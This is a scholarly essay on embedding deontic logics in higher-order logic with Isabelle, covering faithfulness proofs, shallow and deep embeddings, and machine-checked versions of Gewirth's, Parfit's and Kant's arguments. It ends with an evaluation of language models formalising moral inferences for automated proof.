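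Benzmüller and Parent (2018), in *I/O Logic in HOL*, describe a first attempt that represented formulas as truth values, and "f follows from a" as HOL's implication a ⟶ f. In this encoding the duty to evacuate is provable:

1. The duty holds if some f follows from a ∨ b and (f, e) is one of the norms. Let f be a ∨ b itself.
2. If a is true, then a ∨ b is true too. The two have the same truth value, so here they are the same object, and (a ∨ b, e) is the norm (a, e).
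3. If a is false, then a ∨ b has the same truth value as b, so (a ∨ b, e) is the norm (b, e).
4. By the law of excluded middle, a is either true or false, so (a ∨ b, e) is a norm in either case.

The repair uses worlds, although out₁ has no operator that needs them. Formulas become functions from worlds to truth values, and "f follows from a" becomes ⌊a → f⌋. Nitpick then finds a countermodel to the duty with two worlds. If a is true only at i₂ and b only at i₁, then a ∨ b is true at both worlds, so it is a different proposition from a and from b, and neither norm applies.

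The repaired encoding still only approximates out₁, because at step 3 it considers the consequences of at most three requirements. If four norms apply, it can miss the duty to satisfy all four. Benzmüller and Parent postponed a full definition, but HOL can express one. If C is the set of collected requirements, x is a duty when it is true at every world where they are all true:

∀w. ((∀y. (C y ⟶ y w)) ⟶ x w).

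*I/O Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and colleagues, 2019) encodes two stronger versions of the logic. The first, out₂, allows reasoning by cases, so the duty to evacuate does follow from "fire or flood". In the second, out₄, fulfilling one norm can also satisfy the condition of another. The encoding relies on a theorem by David Makinson and Leon van der Torre, who introduced input/output logic in 2000. Each norm (a, x) becomes the modal formula a → □x. In out₂, y is a duty if the translated norms and the facts together imply □y, and y also follows from the requirements of the norms alone. Without the second condition, contradictory facts would make everything a duty. For out₄, every world must also be accessible from itself.

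One test used the norms (a, b) and (a ∧ b, e), with a as the only fact. Nitpick found a two-world countermodel to the claim that e is obligatory in out₂, and Sledgehammer proved that e is obligatory in out₄.

### What faithfulness requires

An embedding is faithful if a formula φ is valid in the object logic exactly when ⌊φ⌋ follows in HOL from the axioms of the embedding. This combines two requirements:

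- Soundness: whatever follows in HOL is valid in the object logic. The first encoding of out₁ violates this.
- Completeness: whatever is valid in the object logic follows in HOL. The limit of three requirements violates this, and so does Lawniczak's axiom.

One can trust the proofs only if the embedding is sound, and the countermodels only if it is complete, since Nitpick may otherwise report a model that the object logic excludes. A faithful embedding also preserves any flaws in the object logic, so one of Carmo and Jones's logic reproduces the absurd duties that Kjos-Hanssen derived.

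Benzmüller and colleagues proved faithfulness for Carmo and Jones's logic in 2018, and their proof follows the usual pattern:

1. Take any model of the deontic logic and build a HOL model from it. The worlds become the objects of type *i*, and the constants av, pv and ob denote the functions of the same name. Each sentence letter denotes the set of worlds where it is true.
2. Check that the embedding's eight axioms hold in the HOL model. They do, because each axiom restates a condition on av, pv or ob.
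3. Show that every formula is true at the same worlds in both models. This holds for sentence letters by construction. For a longer formula, assume that it holds for the parts. In the case of O(ψ/φ), the assumption means that φ denotes the same set of worlds in both models, and so does ψ. Since ob is also the same, both models give the same verdict on whether ψ ∈ ob(φ).
4. Conversely, turn any HOL model of the axioms into a model of the deontic logic in which the same formulas are true at the same worlds.

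To prove soundness, suppose φ is not valid in the deontic logic. Then some deontic model refutes it. By steps 1 to 3, a HOL model of the axioms refutes ⌊φ⌋, so ⌊φ⌋ does not follow in HOL. Step 4 proves completeness in the same way, starting from a HOL model that refutes ⌊φ⌋.

### Henkin's general models

This proof uses Henkin models of HOL. In a standard model of HOL, the type α ⇒ β contains every function from α to β. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no proof system can derive exactly the formulas true in all standard models. So if validity in HOL meant truth in all standard models, a faithfulness theorem would not guarantee that a valid deontic formula has a proof.

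In 1950 Leon Henkin proposed a wider class of models, in which a function type may contain only some of the functions, as long as every HOL term still denotes something. Fewer formulas are valid with these models, because a valid formula must be true in more of them, and there are proof systems that derive exactly the valid formulas.

The wider class causes a difficulty at step 4, because a Henkin model with infinitely many worlds may lack some sets of worlds, while Carmo and Jones's conditions on ob apply to every set. Benzmüller and colleagues call checking these conditions "straightforward (but tedious)". But the HOL model does not determine whether a missing set is obligatory, or what is obligatory when a missing set is the context, so their construction is incomplete at this step.

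The theorem does not depend on that construction. Carmo and Jones gave axioms from which every formula valid in all finite models is derivable. The usual arguments that these axioms are valid use only sets of worlds that HOL terms denote, so they also work inside HOL. Every valid formula should therefore have a proof in HOL. The difficulty does not arise for SDL or system E. SDL's only condition is seriality, which does not involve sets of worlds, and system E has no conditions.

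### Shallow and deep embeddings

With only a shallow embedding, half of the faithfulness claim lies outside HOL. ⌊φ⌋ is a HOL statement, but "φ is valid according to the textbook definition" is not, so the proof has to be on paper. A deep embedding moves the textbook definition into HOL. Its formulas are data, which constructors such as Not, Imp and Ob build up from sentence letters, and a function called *true* evaluates them. The difference for obligation is as follows, with W for the set of worlds and V for the truth values of the sentence letters:

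| Embedding | The formula | Its truth at w |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | The datum Ob φ | true W R V (Ob φ) w is defined as ∀v. (W v ∧ R w v ⟶ true W R V φ v) |
| Shallow | The function λw. ∀v. (R w v ⟶ φ v) | The value of the function at w |

In 2025, Benzmüller put both deep and shallow embeddings of propositional modal logic into one Isabelle development. A recursive function t translates deep formulas into shallow ones, so t(Ob φ) is O(t φ) if we write the logic's box as O. When W contains every world of type *i*, φ is true at w in the deep embedding if and only if (t φ) w is true. The Isabelle proof is one line, which uses induction on φ and a standard tactic for each case. For Ob, both sides of the equivalence unfold to the same statement about accessible worlds.

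This theorem concerns a single relation R and valuation V, both unspecified constants. Validity in the deep embedding means truth under all relations and valuations, and HOL cannot generalise over its own constants. Benzmüller therefore added a heavier shallow embedding, in which a formula is a function of W, R and V as well as of the world. Its faithfulness theorem covers all relations at once, but the automated tools do slightly worse with it. Since the theorem holds for each relation separately, restricting it to serial relations gives the corresponding result for SDL without a new proof.

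In July 2026 Benzmüller and Kirchner extended the method to first-order modal logic with one domain of individuals for all worlds. They replaced the constants by parameters of an Isabelle "locale", a named context that users can instantiate in different ways. Their main result is that a formula is valid in the deep embedding exactly when its light shallow translation is valid for every choice of the parameters. One can therefore prove a formula in the light embedding and transfer the result to the deep one in one line, as Benzmüller and Kirchner did for axiom K.

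The quantifiers made this proof much harder. In the deep embedding, "there is an x" contains the name of a variable, and an assignment maps each name to an individual. The light shallow quantifier ranges over the names, which are the natural numbers. If the domain is uncountable, like the set of points in time, there are too few names for the quantifier to cover every individual.

To solve this, Benzmüller and Kirchner proved a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem in Isabelle. Every model has a countable part in which the same formulas are true at the same worlds. The construction works like this:

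1. Start with countably many individuals and worlds of the original model.
2. If "something is φ" is true at one of these worlds, add an individual that is φ there. If "possibly φ" is true, add an accessible world where φ is true.
3. The new individuals and worlds may require further additions, so repeat step 2 without end and collect everything added.

The result is still countable and contains an example for every true claim of existence or possibility. The mechanised proof is about 350 lines long.

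The formal language has only two-place relation symbols. It has no identity sign, no names or descriptions such as "the Pope", and no quantifiers over properties or propositions. A variable denotes the same individual at every world. Norms about people who exist at only some worlds are also excluded, because they need varying domains, which Benzmüller and Kirchner leave to future work. The embeddings used for norms about people quantify over individuals directly instead of over names, so the theorem does not apply to them as it stands.

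Both machine proofs compare one encoding with another. Someone still has to check that the deep embedding matches the textbook, but this is easier because the embedding's clauses copy the textbook's almost symbol for symbol.

### Proofs on paper and proofs by machine

In May 2026 Benzmüller and colleagues wrote that many embeddings had pen-and-paper proofs, but that only propositional and first-order modal logic had mechanised ones. The work published that July also concerns modal logic, so for deontic logics the position is as follows:

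| Logic | Proof that the embedding is faithful |
|---|---|
| SDL | By machine for the underlying modal logic, restricted to serial relations |
| System E, with the optimality rule | Pen and paper |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | Pen and paper |
| out₂ and out₄ | Pen and paper, for finitely many norms and facts |
| out₁, as encoded in 2018 | None, since the encoding is an approximation |

In *Discursive Input/Output Logic*, Farjami (2020) collects the proofs for system E and for Carmo and Jones's logic, and adds one for input/output operations on Boolean algebras.

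Paper proofs can contain slips that a proof assistant would reject. In the 2018 proof for Carmo and Jones's logic, the case for O(ψ/φ) swaps the condition and the duty. Swapping the letters back restores the argument. A paper proof also applies to the printed definitions, which may differ from those in an Isabelle file. Benzmüller suggests that his technique could replace many of the earlier paper proofs. This looks feasible for system E, since its truth conditions need only one relation between worlds.

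### Equivalent sentences as one object

Even a faithful shallow embedding limits which logics one can study. Formulas that are true at the same worlds are the same HOL function, so the replacement rule RE holds for every operator on them, even an undefined constant. Nitpick therefore cannot find a countermodel to RE. The first encoding of out₁ failed for a similar reason, since it treated any two formulas with the same truth value as identical.

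SDL, system E and Carmo and Jones's logic all contain RE, so they can be embedded without loss. But some repairs of the paradoxes require a logic without RE. For example, anyone who accepts the free choice inference about cake and fruit has to reject RE. Otherwise, permission to have cake would imply permission to have cake and leave without paying. Hansen's argument against Danielsson's restriction of RM also depends on RE, because Hansen rewrites the duty to post and write the letter in a longer, equivalent form. One could answer Hansen by rejecting RE, but not in this encoding, which builds RE in.

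Other encodings can make finer distinctions:

- Formulas may depend on two worlds, as in Li's logic of the guard who ought to know about the robbery. Their type is then *i* ⇒ (*i* ⇒ *bool*). "Someone is robbing the bank" and "someone is actually robbing the bank" agree whenever the two worlds are the same, but they can differ otherwise, so O can treat them differently.
- Formulas may be sets of states instead of sets of worlds, as in Fine's truthmaker semantics.
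- Propositions may have a base type of their own, with a constant that assigns each one the worlds where it is true. Two propositions can then be true at the same worlds without being identical. The connectives on this type need axioms, which may turn out to be inconsistent.
- In a deep embedding, φ and ¬¬φ are different data, so the truth function can give Ob φ and Ob ¬¬φ different values.

HOL itself therefore does not rule out such logics. Benzmüller and colleagues discuss an embedding of Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects, in which two properties can be distinct even if they necessarily apply to the same things.

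### The objection that HOL favours classical logic

LogiKEy defines every other logic in HOL, which is classical, and this may build classical assumptions into the results. The first encoding of out₁ supports this concern, because HOL's law of excluded middle helped to prove a duty that the object logic rejects.

Benzmüller and colleagues share part of this worry and warn against "logical imperialism", by which they mean building large libraries on a single logic that nobody questions any more. Some libraries, for instance, define 1/0 as 0 because this simplifies proofs. It is then a theorem that dividing any number by zero gives the same result, and later users may mistake this for a mathematical fact.

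They reply that an object logic need not inherit the laws of HOL. Intuitionistic logic, for example, rejects φ ∨ ¬φ but can be embedded in HOL. In the embedding, ¬φ is true at a world only if φ is false at every world accessible from it. So if φ is false at w but true at some world accessible from w, neither φ nor ¬φ is true at w. HOL's excluded middle implies only that φ is either true or not true at w. The relevant test is faithfulness, because a faithful embedding adds no theorems to the object logic.

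A monist, who believes there is one correct logic, could object that a sufficiently rich foundation would make the many object logics unnecessary. Benzmüller and colleagues regard Zalta's *Principia Logico-Metaphysica*, which is meant to serve both mathematics and metaphysics, as a serious proposal for such a foundation. They answer that its assumptions are substantial and that people who reject them would have to work against the system. They add that embedding Zalta's system in HOL exposed a known paradox that had returned to it unnoticed, and that the system has since been corrected.

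This is a good defence of studying many object logics, but it does not make the reasoning about them neutral. The proofs in HOL about a logic are classical even when the logic is not, so someone who rejects excluded middle everywhere may accept the definitions and still reject some of the proofs. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that HOL is replaceable and that they chose it for practical reasons, chiefly its mature automation. But that automation works better for some object logics than for others. Benzmüller and colleagues concede that automation is harder for Zalta's system, partly because the system distinguishes necessarily equivalent properties. A deontic logic without RE is likely to present the same difficulty.

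## Ethical arguments and moral inferences tested by machine

Before Isabelle can check an ethical argument, someone has to choose the argument's premises, logic and operators. In projects on Gewirth, Parfit, Kant and medical ethics, these choices led to most of the interesting results and nearly all of the mistakes.

### Gewirth's argument from agency to rights

Gewirth's derivation of rights from the fact that people act for purposes runs roughly as follows in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*:

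1. I act for a purpose, so I regard the purpose as good. ("Good" means only "worth achieving", so this is true of burglars too.)
2. I cannot achieve any purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore have them, and other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. So I have a right to freedom and well-being.
5. My ground for claiming this right is only that I am an agent with purposes, and every other agent has the same ground.
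6. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

The claim in line 4 is prudential because it protects only my own interests, while the claim in line 6 is moral. Gewirth called the resulting rule the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires me to act in accord with the rights of the people my action affects as well as my own.

The word "I" refers to whoever uses it. To represent this, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller borrowed the idea of a context from the philosopher David Kaplan. In their version, a context c consists of a speaker, Agent(c), and a world, World(c). A sentence expresses a proposition only in a context, so "I am hungry" expresses one proposition when Ann says it and another when Ben does. Formulas now have the type *c* ⇒ σ, where *c* is the type of contexts.

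A sentence is *indexically valid* if it is true in every context at the world of that context:

∀c. φ c (World c).

"I am speaking" is true whenever someone says it, though the speaker could have kept silent. Such a sentence can be indexically valid without being true at every world, so necessitation fails for indexical validity. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use this kind of validity for claims that every agent must accept from their own standpoint. They also add an operator □ᴰ, where □ᴰφ means that φ is indexically valid, or "a priori" true.

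The logic is Carmo and Jones's, with Oₚ for ideal obligation, ◇ₚ for what was once possible and ◇ₐ for what is still possible. Gewirth himself supplied the premises that people regard their purposes, and whatever they need for them, as good, and that they need freedom and well-being for every purpose. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, explain what they had to add. Besides assuming that everyone could have freedom and well-being and could also lack them, they used four further premises:

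| Added premise | Formula |
|---|---|
| Whoever acts for a purpose does so in every context | Acts(a) → □ᴰActs(a) |
| Whatever is possible is obligatory given that it is a priori good in a's eyes | ◇ₚφ → O(φ/□ᴰGood(a, φ)) |
| What ought to be ought to be possible | Oₚφ → Oₚ◇ₐφ |
| Someone interferes with φ exactly when φ is no longer possible | ∃b Interferes(b, φ) ↔ ¬◇ₐφ |

Let f be "I have freedom and well-being". The proof is then:

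1. I act for a purpose, so I do so in every context.
2. In every context, then, some purpose is good in my eyes, and since I need f for it, f is good in my eyes too. So f is a priori good in my eyes.
3. By the premise about goodness, f is obligatory given that it is a priori good in my eyes.
4. This condition is true at every world, and f could be true or false, so factual detachment gives Oₚf.
5. By the premise about possibility, Oₚ◇ₐf.
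6. By the premise about interference, it ought to be that nobody interferes with f. That is the definition of a right to f.

The proof works for any individual in any context, so it covers every agent. Isabelle checks it in under a second, and Nitpick finds a two-world model of the premises.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the additions as repairs to minor gaps in Gewirth's argument. "Ought implies can" is already a theorem of Carmo and Jones's logic, but step 5 needs the stronger "ought implies ought to be possible", which is closer to Gewirth's own wording. They also assert the premise about interference at every world, and report that the tools could not determine whether indexical validity would be enough. A model with two worlds shows that it would not. Suppose I have freedom and well-being at the actual world but lack them at the other, although nobody interferes with anything there.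 The premise then holds at the actual world. But nobody interferes with f at either world, so nobody could violate a duty not to interfere. Oₚ requires that a violation be possible, so the duty does not hold.

A more serious fault remains in the premise about goodness. Take any φ that is possible:

1. By the premise, φ is obligatory given that it is a priori good in a's eyes.
2. Whether φ is a priori good does not vary from world to world, so this condition is true at every world or at none.
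3. In Carmo and Jones's logic, nothing is obligatory under a condition that is true at no world. So the condition is true at every world.
4. It follows that φ is a priori good in a's eyes, and that φ is obligatory without any condition.

Everything possible is therefore obligatory and good from everyone's point of view. Since it is possible for me to lack freedom and well-being, the rest of Gewirth's proof also gives me a right to lack them. The first two steps of the proof are then unnecessary, because even people who never act for a purpose get both rights. A consistency check cannot reveal this, since the logic allows conflicting duties.

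Changing the premise to ◇ₚφ ∧ □ᴰGood(a, φ) → O(φ/⊤) repairs the fault, because the premise then applies only to what is a priori good. The proof still works with a small change to steps 3 and 4, and there is then a two-world model in which agents have a right to freedom and well-being but no right to lack them.

Critics who accept that the repaired proof is valid have to reject a premise. Alasdair MacIntyre objected that needing something is different from having a right to it. In the encoding, this objection applies to the premise about goodness, which turns a value into an obligation. Gewirth did not state this premise, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the weakest they could find for the purpose.

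Another common objection is that a prudential "ought" does not become a moral one merely because everyone has a prudential "ought". The encoding does not answer this, because it uses a single operator Oₚ for everyone. If we instead write Oᵃφ for "φ ought to be, from a's standpoint", the proof shows that from my standpoint nobody should interfere with my freedom, and that from your standpoint nobody should interfere with yours. It does not show that from my standpoint I should leave your freedom alone. A defender of Gewirth has to argue for that step, but the encoding's single operator makes the argument unnecessary.

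The premise about interference is also doubtful, since it implies that somebody has interfered with my well-being if an illness makes it impossible. In its place, the proof needs only the weaker assumptions that interference makes f impossible and that somebody could interfere.

The Isabelle theorem is also stronger than Gewirth's conclusion in one respect. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Gewirth argued that rational agents must *accept* that all agents have rights, whereas the theorem is that all agents do have rights.

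### Parfit's mere addition argument

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed what he called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion very happy people, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. A simpler puzzle, the mere addition paradox, leads there by repetition. It compares three populations, here with invented welfare levels:

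| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A | One group, at level 100 |
| A⁺ | A group like A, at level 100, and a second group of the same size at level 40 |
| B | As many people as in A⁺, all at level 75 |

Three judgements seem plausible. A⁺ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living does not make things worse. B is better than A⁺, because it has higher total and average welfare and is more equal. A is better than B, because otherwise we could repeat the reasoning until we reached an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

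Parent and Benzmüller translated these judgements into conditional obligations and permissions. "φ is at least as good as ψ" becomes P(φ/φ ∨ ψ), which means that φ is permitted given that one of the two is true. "φ is better than ψ" adds that ψ is then forbidden. The premises are:

- A is better than B: P(A/A ∨ B) ∧ O(¬B/A ∨ B)
- A⁺ is at least as good as A: P(A⁺/A ∨ A⁺)
- B is better than A⁺: P(B/A⁺ ∨ B) ∧ O(¬A⁺/A⁺ ∨ B)

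Whether they are consistent depends on the ranking of worlds and on whether "best" means optimal or maximal. Larry Temkin and others have proposed escaping the paradox by denying that "better than" is transitive. Parent and Benzmüller also tested three weaker conditions:

- *Quasi-transitivity*: if a is strictly better than b and b is strictly better than c, then a is strictly better than c. Equal goodness need not be transitive.
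- *Acyclicity*: no chain of strictly better worlds leads back to its starting point.
- *Interval order*: the ranking is total, and if a ≥ b and c ≥ d, then a ≥ d or c ≥ b. This allows for differences too small to notice, so a and b may be equally good, and b and c too, although a and c are not.

| Condition on the ranking | Optimality | Maximality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Consistent | Consistent |
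| Transitive and total | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Transitive | Inconsistent | Inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds |
| Interval order | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Quasi-transitive | Consistent | Inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds |
| Acyclic | Consistent | Consistent |

Lewis's rule gives the same results as optimality.

With optimality and a transitive ranking, the contradiction takes a few steps:

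1. Some A-world a is at least as good as every world where A or B is true.
2. Some A⁺-world is at least as good as a.
3. Some B-world b is at least as good as that A⁺-world.
4. By transitivity, b is at least as good as a, and so at least as good as every world where A or B is true.
5. So b is one of the best of these worlds, although B is forbidden given A ∨ B.

The proof for maximality starts from an A⁺-world that no world with A or A⁺ surpasses. Since A⁺ is forbidden given A⁺ ∨ B, some better world has B, and it has neither A nor A⁺. But B is forbidden given A ∨ B, so some still better world has A or B. By quasi-transitivity, that world is also better than the original A⁺-world, so it too has B but neither A nor A⁺. Repeating this reasoning gives an endless series of better worlds, which a finite set cannot contain. Sledgehammer proved the contradiction for up to seven worlds, and Parent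 and Benzmüller proved the general result by hand.

With infinitely many worlds and a transitive ranking, maximality allows a model with two parts. In one part, an endless series of ever better B-worlds lies above an A⁺-world. In the other, an A-world is better than a B-world. No world in one part is comparable with any world in the other. This is hard to accept as an account of Parfit's case, because the B-worlds all contain the same population with the same welfare, so something else must make each one better than the last. Parent and Benzmüller also find this solution questionable, since maximality makes everything obligatory under a condition with no best worlds.

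Some prefer to weaken transitivity, which they consider less extreme than rejecting it. Acyclicity works under every rule. In one such model, an A-world is better than a B-world, which is better than an A⁺-world, which is as good as the A-world. But this model only restates the three judgements and does not explain how they can all be true. Quasi-transitivity keeps more of our ordinary notion of "better", but in a finite model it works only under optimality. There it also requires some worlds to be incomparable, because optimality and maximality agree on total rankings. Anyone who adopts this solution therefore has to explain which outcomes are incomparable, and why.

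None of this shows whether the three judgements are true. Total utilitarians, who rank populations by the sum of their welfare, deny that A is better than B. The translation can also be disputed, because its definition of "better" implies that if buying your friend dinner is better than not buying it, then not buying it is forbidden. Nothing could then be better than what duty requires.

### Kant's universal law

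Kant's formula of universal law forbids acting on a maxim, or personal principle, unless you can will that everybody act on it. On Christine Korsgaard's interpretation, a maxim fails if acting on it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone did so. For example, a false promise to repay a loan works only because lenders trust borrowers, and that trust would end if everyone in need of money made false promises.

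Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, added this test as an axiom to the Isabelle encoding of Carmo and Jones's logic. A maxim is a triple (C, D, G): in circumstances C, do D to achieve goal G. C and G are propositions, while D is a property of persons. The main definitions are:

- Person a *wills* the maxim if C → D(a).
- The maxim is *effective* for a if G is true exactly when a wills it.
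- The maxim is *not universalisable* for a if it is not effective for a at any world where everyone wills it.

By the axiom, a well-formed maxim that is not universalisable is prohibited.

Singh's proof that lying is prohibited is a clear formal version of Korsgaard's argument. It assumes that a lie achieves its goal only if someone believes it, and that nobody believes a statement if everyone utters it as a falsehood. If everyone wills the maxim, nobody believes the lie, so the lie does not achieve its goal and the maxim is not effective.

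The restriction to well-formed maxims is there because Singh found that the axiom is otherwise inconsistent. It should exclude maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already include the act and the goal. The published definition is

∀w. (¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → D(a))) w.

Both conditionals must be false at every world, so a maxim is well-formed for agent a only if, at every world, C is true, G is false and a does not do D. The "not" should come before the quantifier over worlds, so that the condition requires only that the circumstances guarantee neither the act nor the goal.

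Under the published definition, the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim. Person a never wills such a maxim, so there is no world where everyone wills it, and it is trivially not universalisable. Yet Singh reports a proof that joking is permissible, and the proof assumes that the maxim of joking is well-formed. If the Isabelle file has the same definition and "permissible" means "not prohibited", the proof's assumptions contradict the axiom.

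Correcting the definition would still leave a gap, because the axiom prohibits maxims that fail the test but does not permit those that pass. The proof about joking does not cite the axiom. The proof that you may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is uses neither the axiom nor the assumptions about belief that are meant to support Korsgaard's argument. Singh explains that these assumptions are too weak to yield a prohibition. That would explain why no prohibition can be proved, but it would not prove that the lie is permitted.

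Singh also wrote eight tests, which check, for example, whether obligations can contradict each other and whether the system can prohibit killing, which would still be possible if everyone did it. Singh's version passed all eight, Moshe Kroy's earlier formalisation passed two, and Carmo and Jones's logic on its own passed none. But Singh used the same tests to develop the system, and none of them revealed the problem with well-formed maxims.

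In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) represents effectiveness by causation instead of an equivalence. A maxim consists only of an act and a purpose. Olson omits the circumstances because people could tailor them to pass the test, as in "when my name is John Doe, I will lie to get money". Olson forms the universal law by replacing names with variables. If Karli makes a false promise to Jan to get money for travel, the law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. The maxim is impermissible if willing both it and the law leads to a contradiction.

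Olson proves by hand that it is wrong to make a false promise to repay, to murder a rival for a job, and never to help others. The first proof assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever makes a false one. Karli's own false promise is then enough to end all trust in such promises, so her maxim contradicts itself before anyone universalises it. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "most".

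Olson uses the third proof to derive a duty to help someone. But the definition of obligation negates the act and leaves the purpose unchanged, so Karli's duty is literally to help someone *in order to have leisure time*.

Both systems also depend on how somebody describes the maxim. Olson notes that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of the murder, and that the murder might pass under that description.

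### Moral inferences in ordinary language

People wrote the formulas in the work on Gewirth, Parfit and Kant, but in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (January 2026), Farjami, Redondi and Valentino had language models write them. They compared four logics: first-order logic, SDL, system E, and Carmo and Jones's logic. Their dataset has 103 cases: 47 on medical ethics, 24 on modal notions such as obligation and necessity, 17 on default reasoning, 10 on common sense and 5 on classical logic. Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how the premises lead to the conclusion.

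In one example, a patient severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The other premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting well-being is good. The conclusion is that one ought to give the treatment, because the patient's refusal is not an autonomous decision.

The model translates the case into one of the logics, and Isabelle checks the syntax, tests the premises for consistency and tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times. Farjami and colleagues tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, both far behind the models of late 2026. The scores are the percentages of cases that ended in a proof:

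| Logic | All cases, DeepSeek-V1 | All cases, GPT-4o | Medical ethics, DeepSeek-V1 | Medical ethics, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 43% | 40% | 15% | 13% |
| SDL | 77% | 78% | 68% | 77% |
| System E | 60% | 51% | 53% | 38% |
| Carmo and Jones | 61% | 75% | 66% | 83% |

First-order logic did best on common sense, scoring 90% and 80%, though on only ten cases, and did badly in medical ethics. It has no deontic operators, so the model has to add even "what is obligatory is permitted" as a premise. The two conditional logics led to more syntax errors than standard deontic logic (SDL), up to 19% of cases for DeepSeek-V1 with Carmo and Jones's logic.

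A proof in this study shows that the *revised* explanation implies the conclusion, and the model is free to add premises when revising. For the feverish patient, only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a proof. GPT-4o had added that when a refusal is not autonomous, the duty to promote well-being by treating the patient takes precedence. This principle is reasonable but is close to the verdict itself. Isabelle cannot check whether it is true or whether the original explanation meant it.

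SDL's high score is surprising for a logic with so many known paradoxes, but the set-up may have helped. The published instructions for SDL require every new constant to be a proposition, so the model cannot name an actual world and has to assert each fact at all worlds. Every fact is then obligatory, including the patient's fever, so conditional duties detach without a special rule. But if a case involved a violated duty, the premises would be contradictory.

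The scores also do not measure whether a logic blocks bad inferences, because every conclusion in the dataset is one that the system is supposed to reach. Ross's paradox would not lower SDL's score, and neither would the absurd duties that Kjos-Hanssen derived in Carmo and Jones's logic. To test for such errors, the dataset would need conclusions that do not follow.
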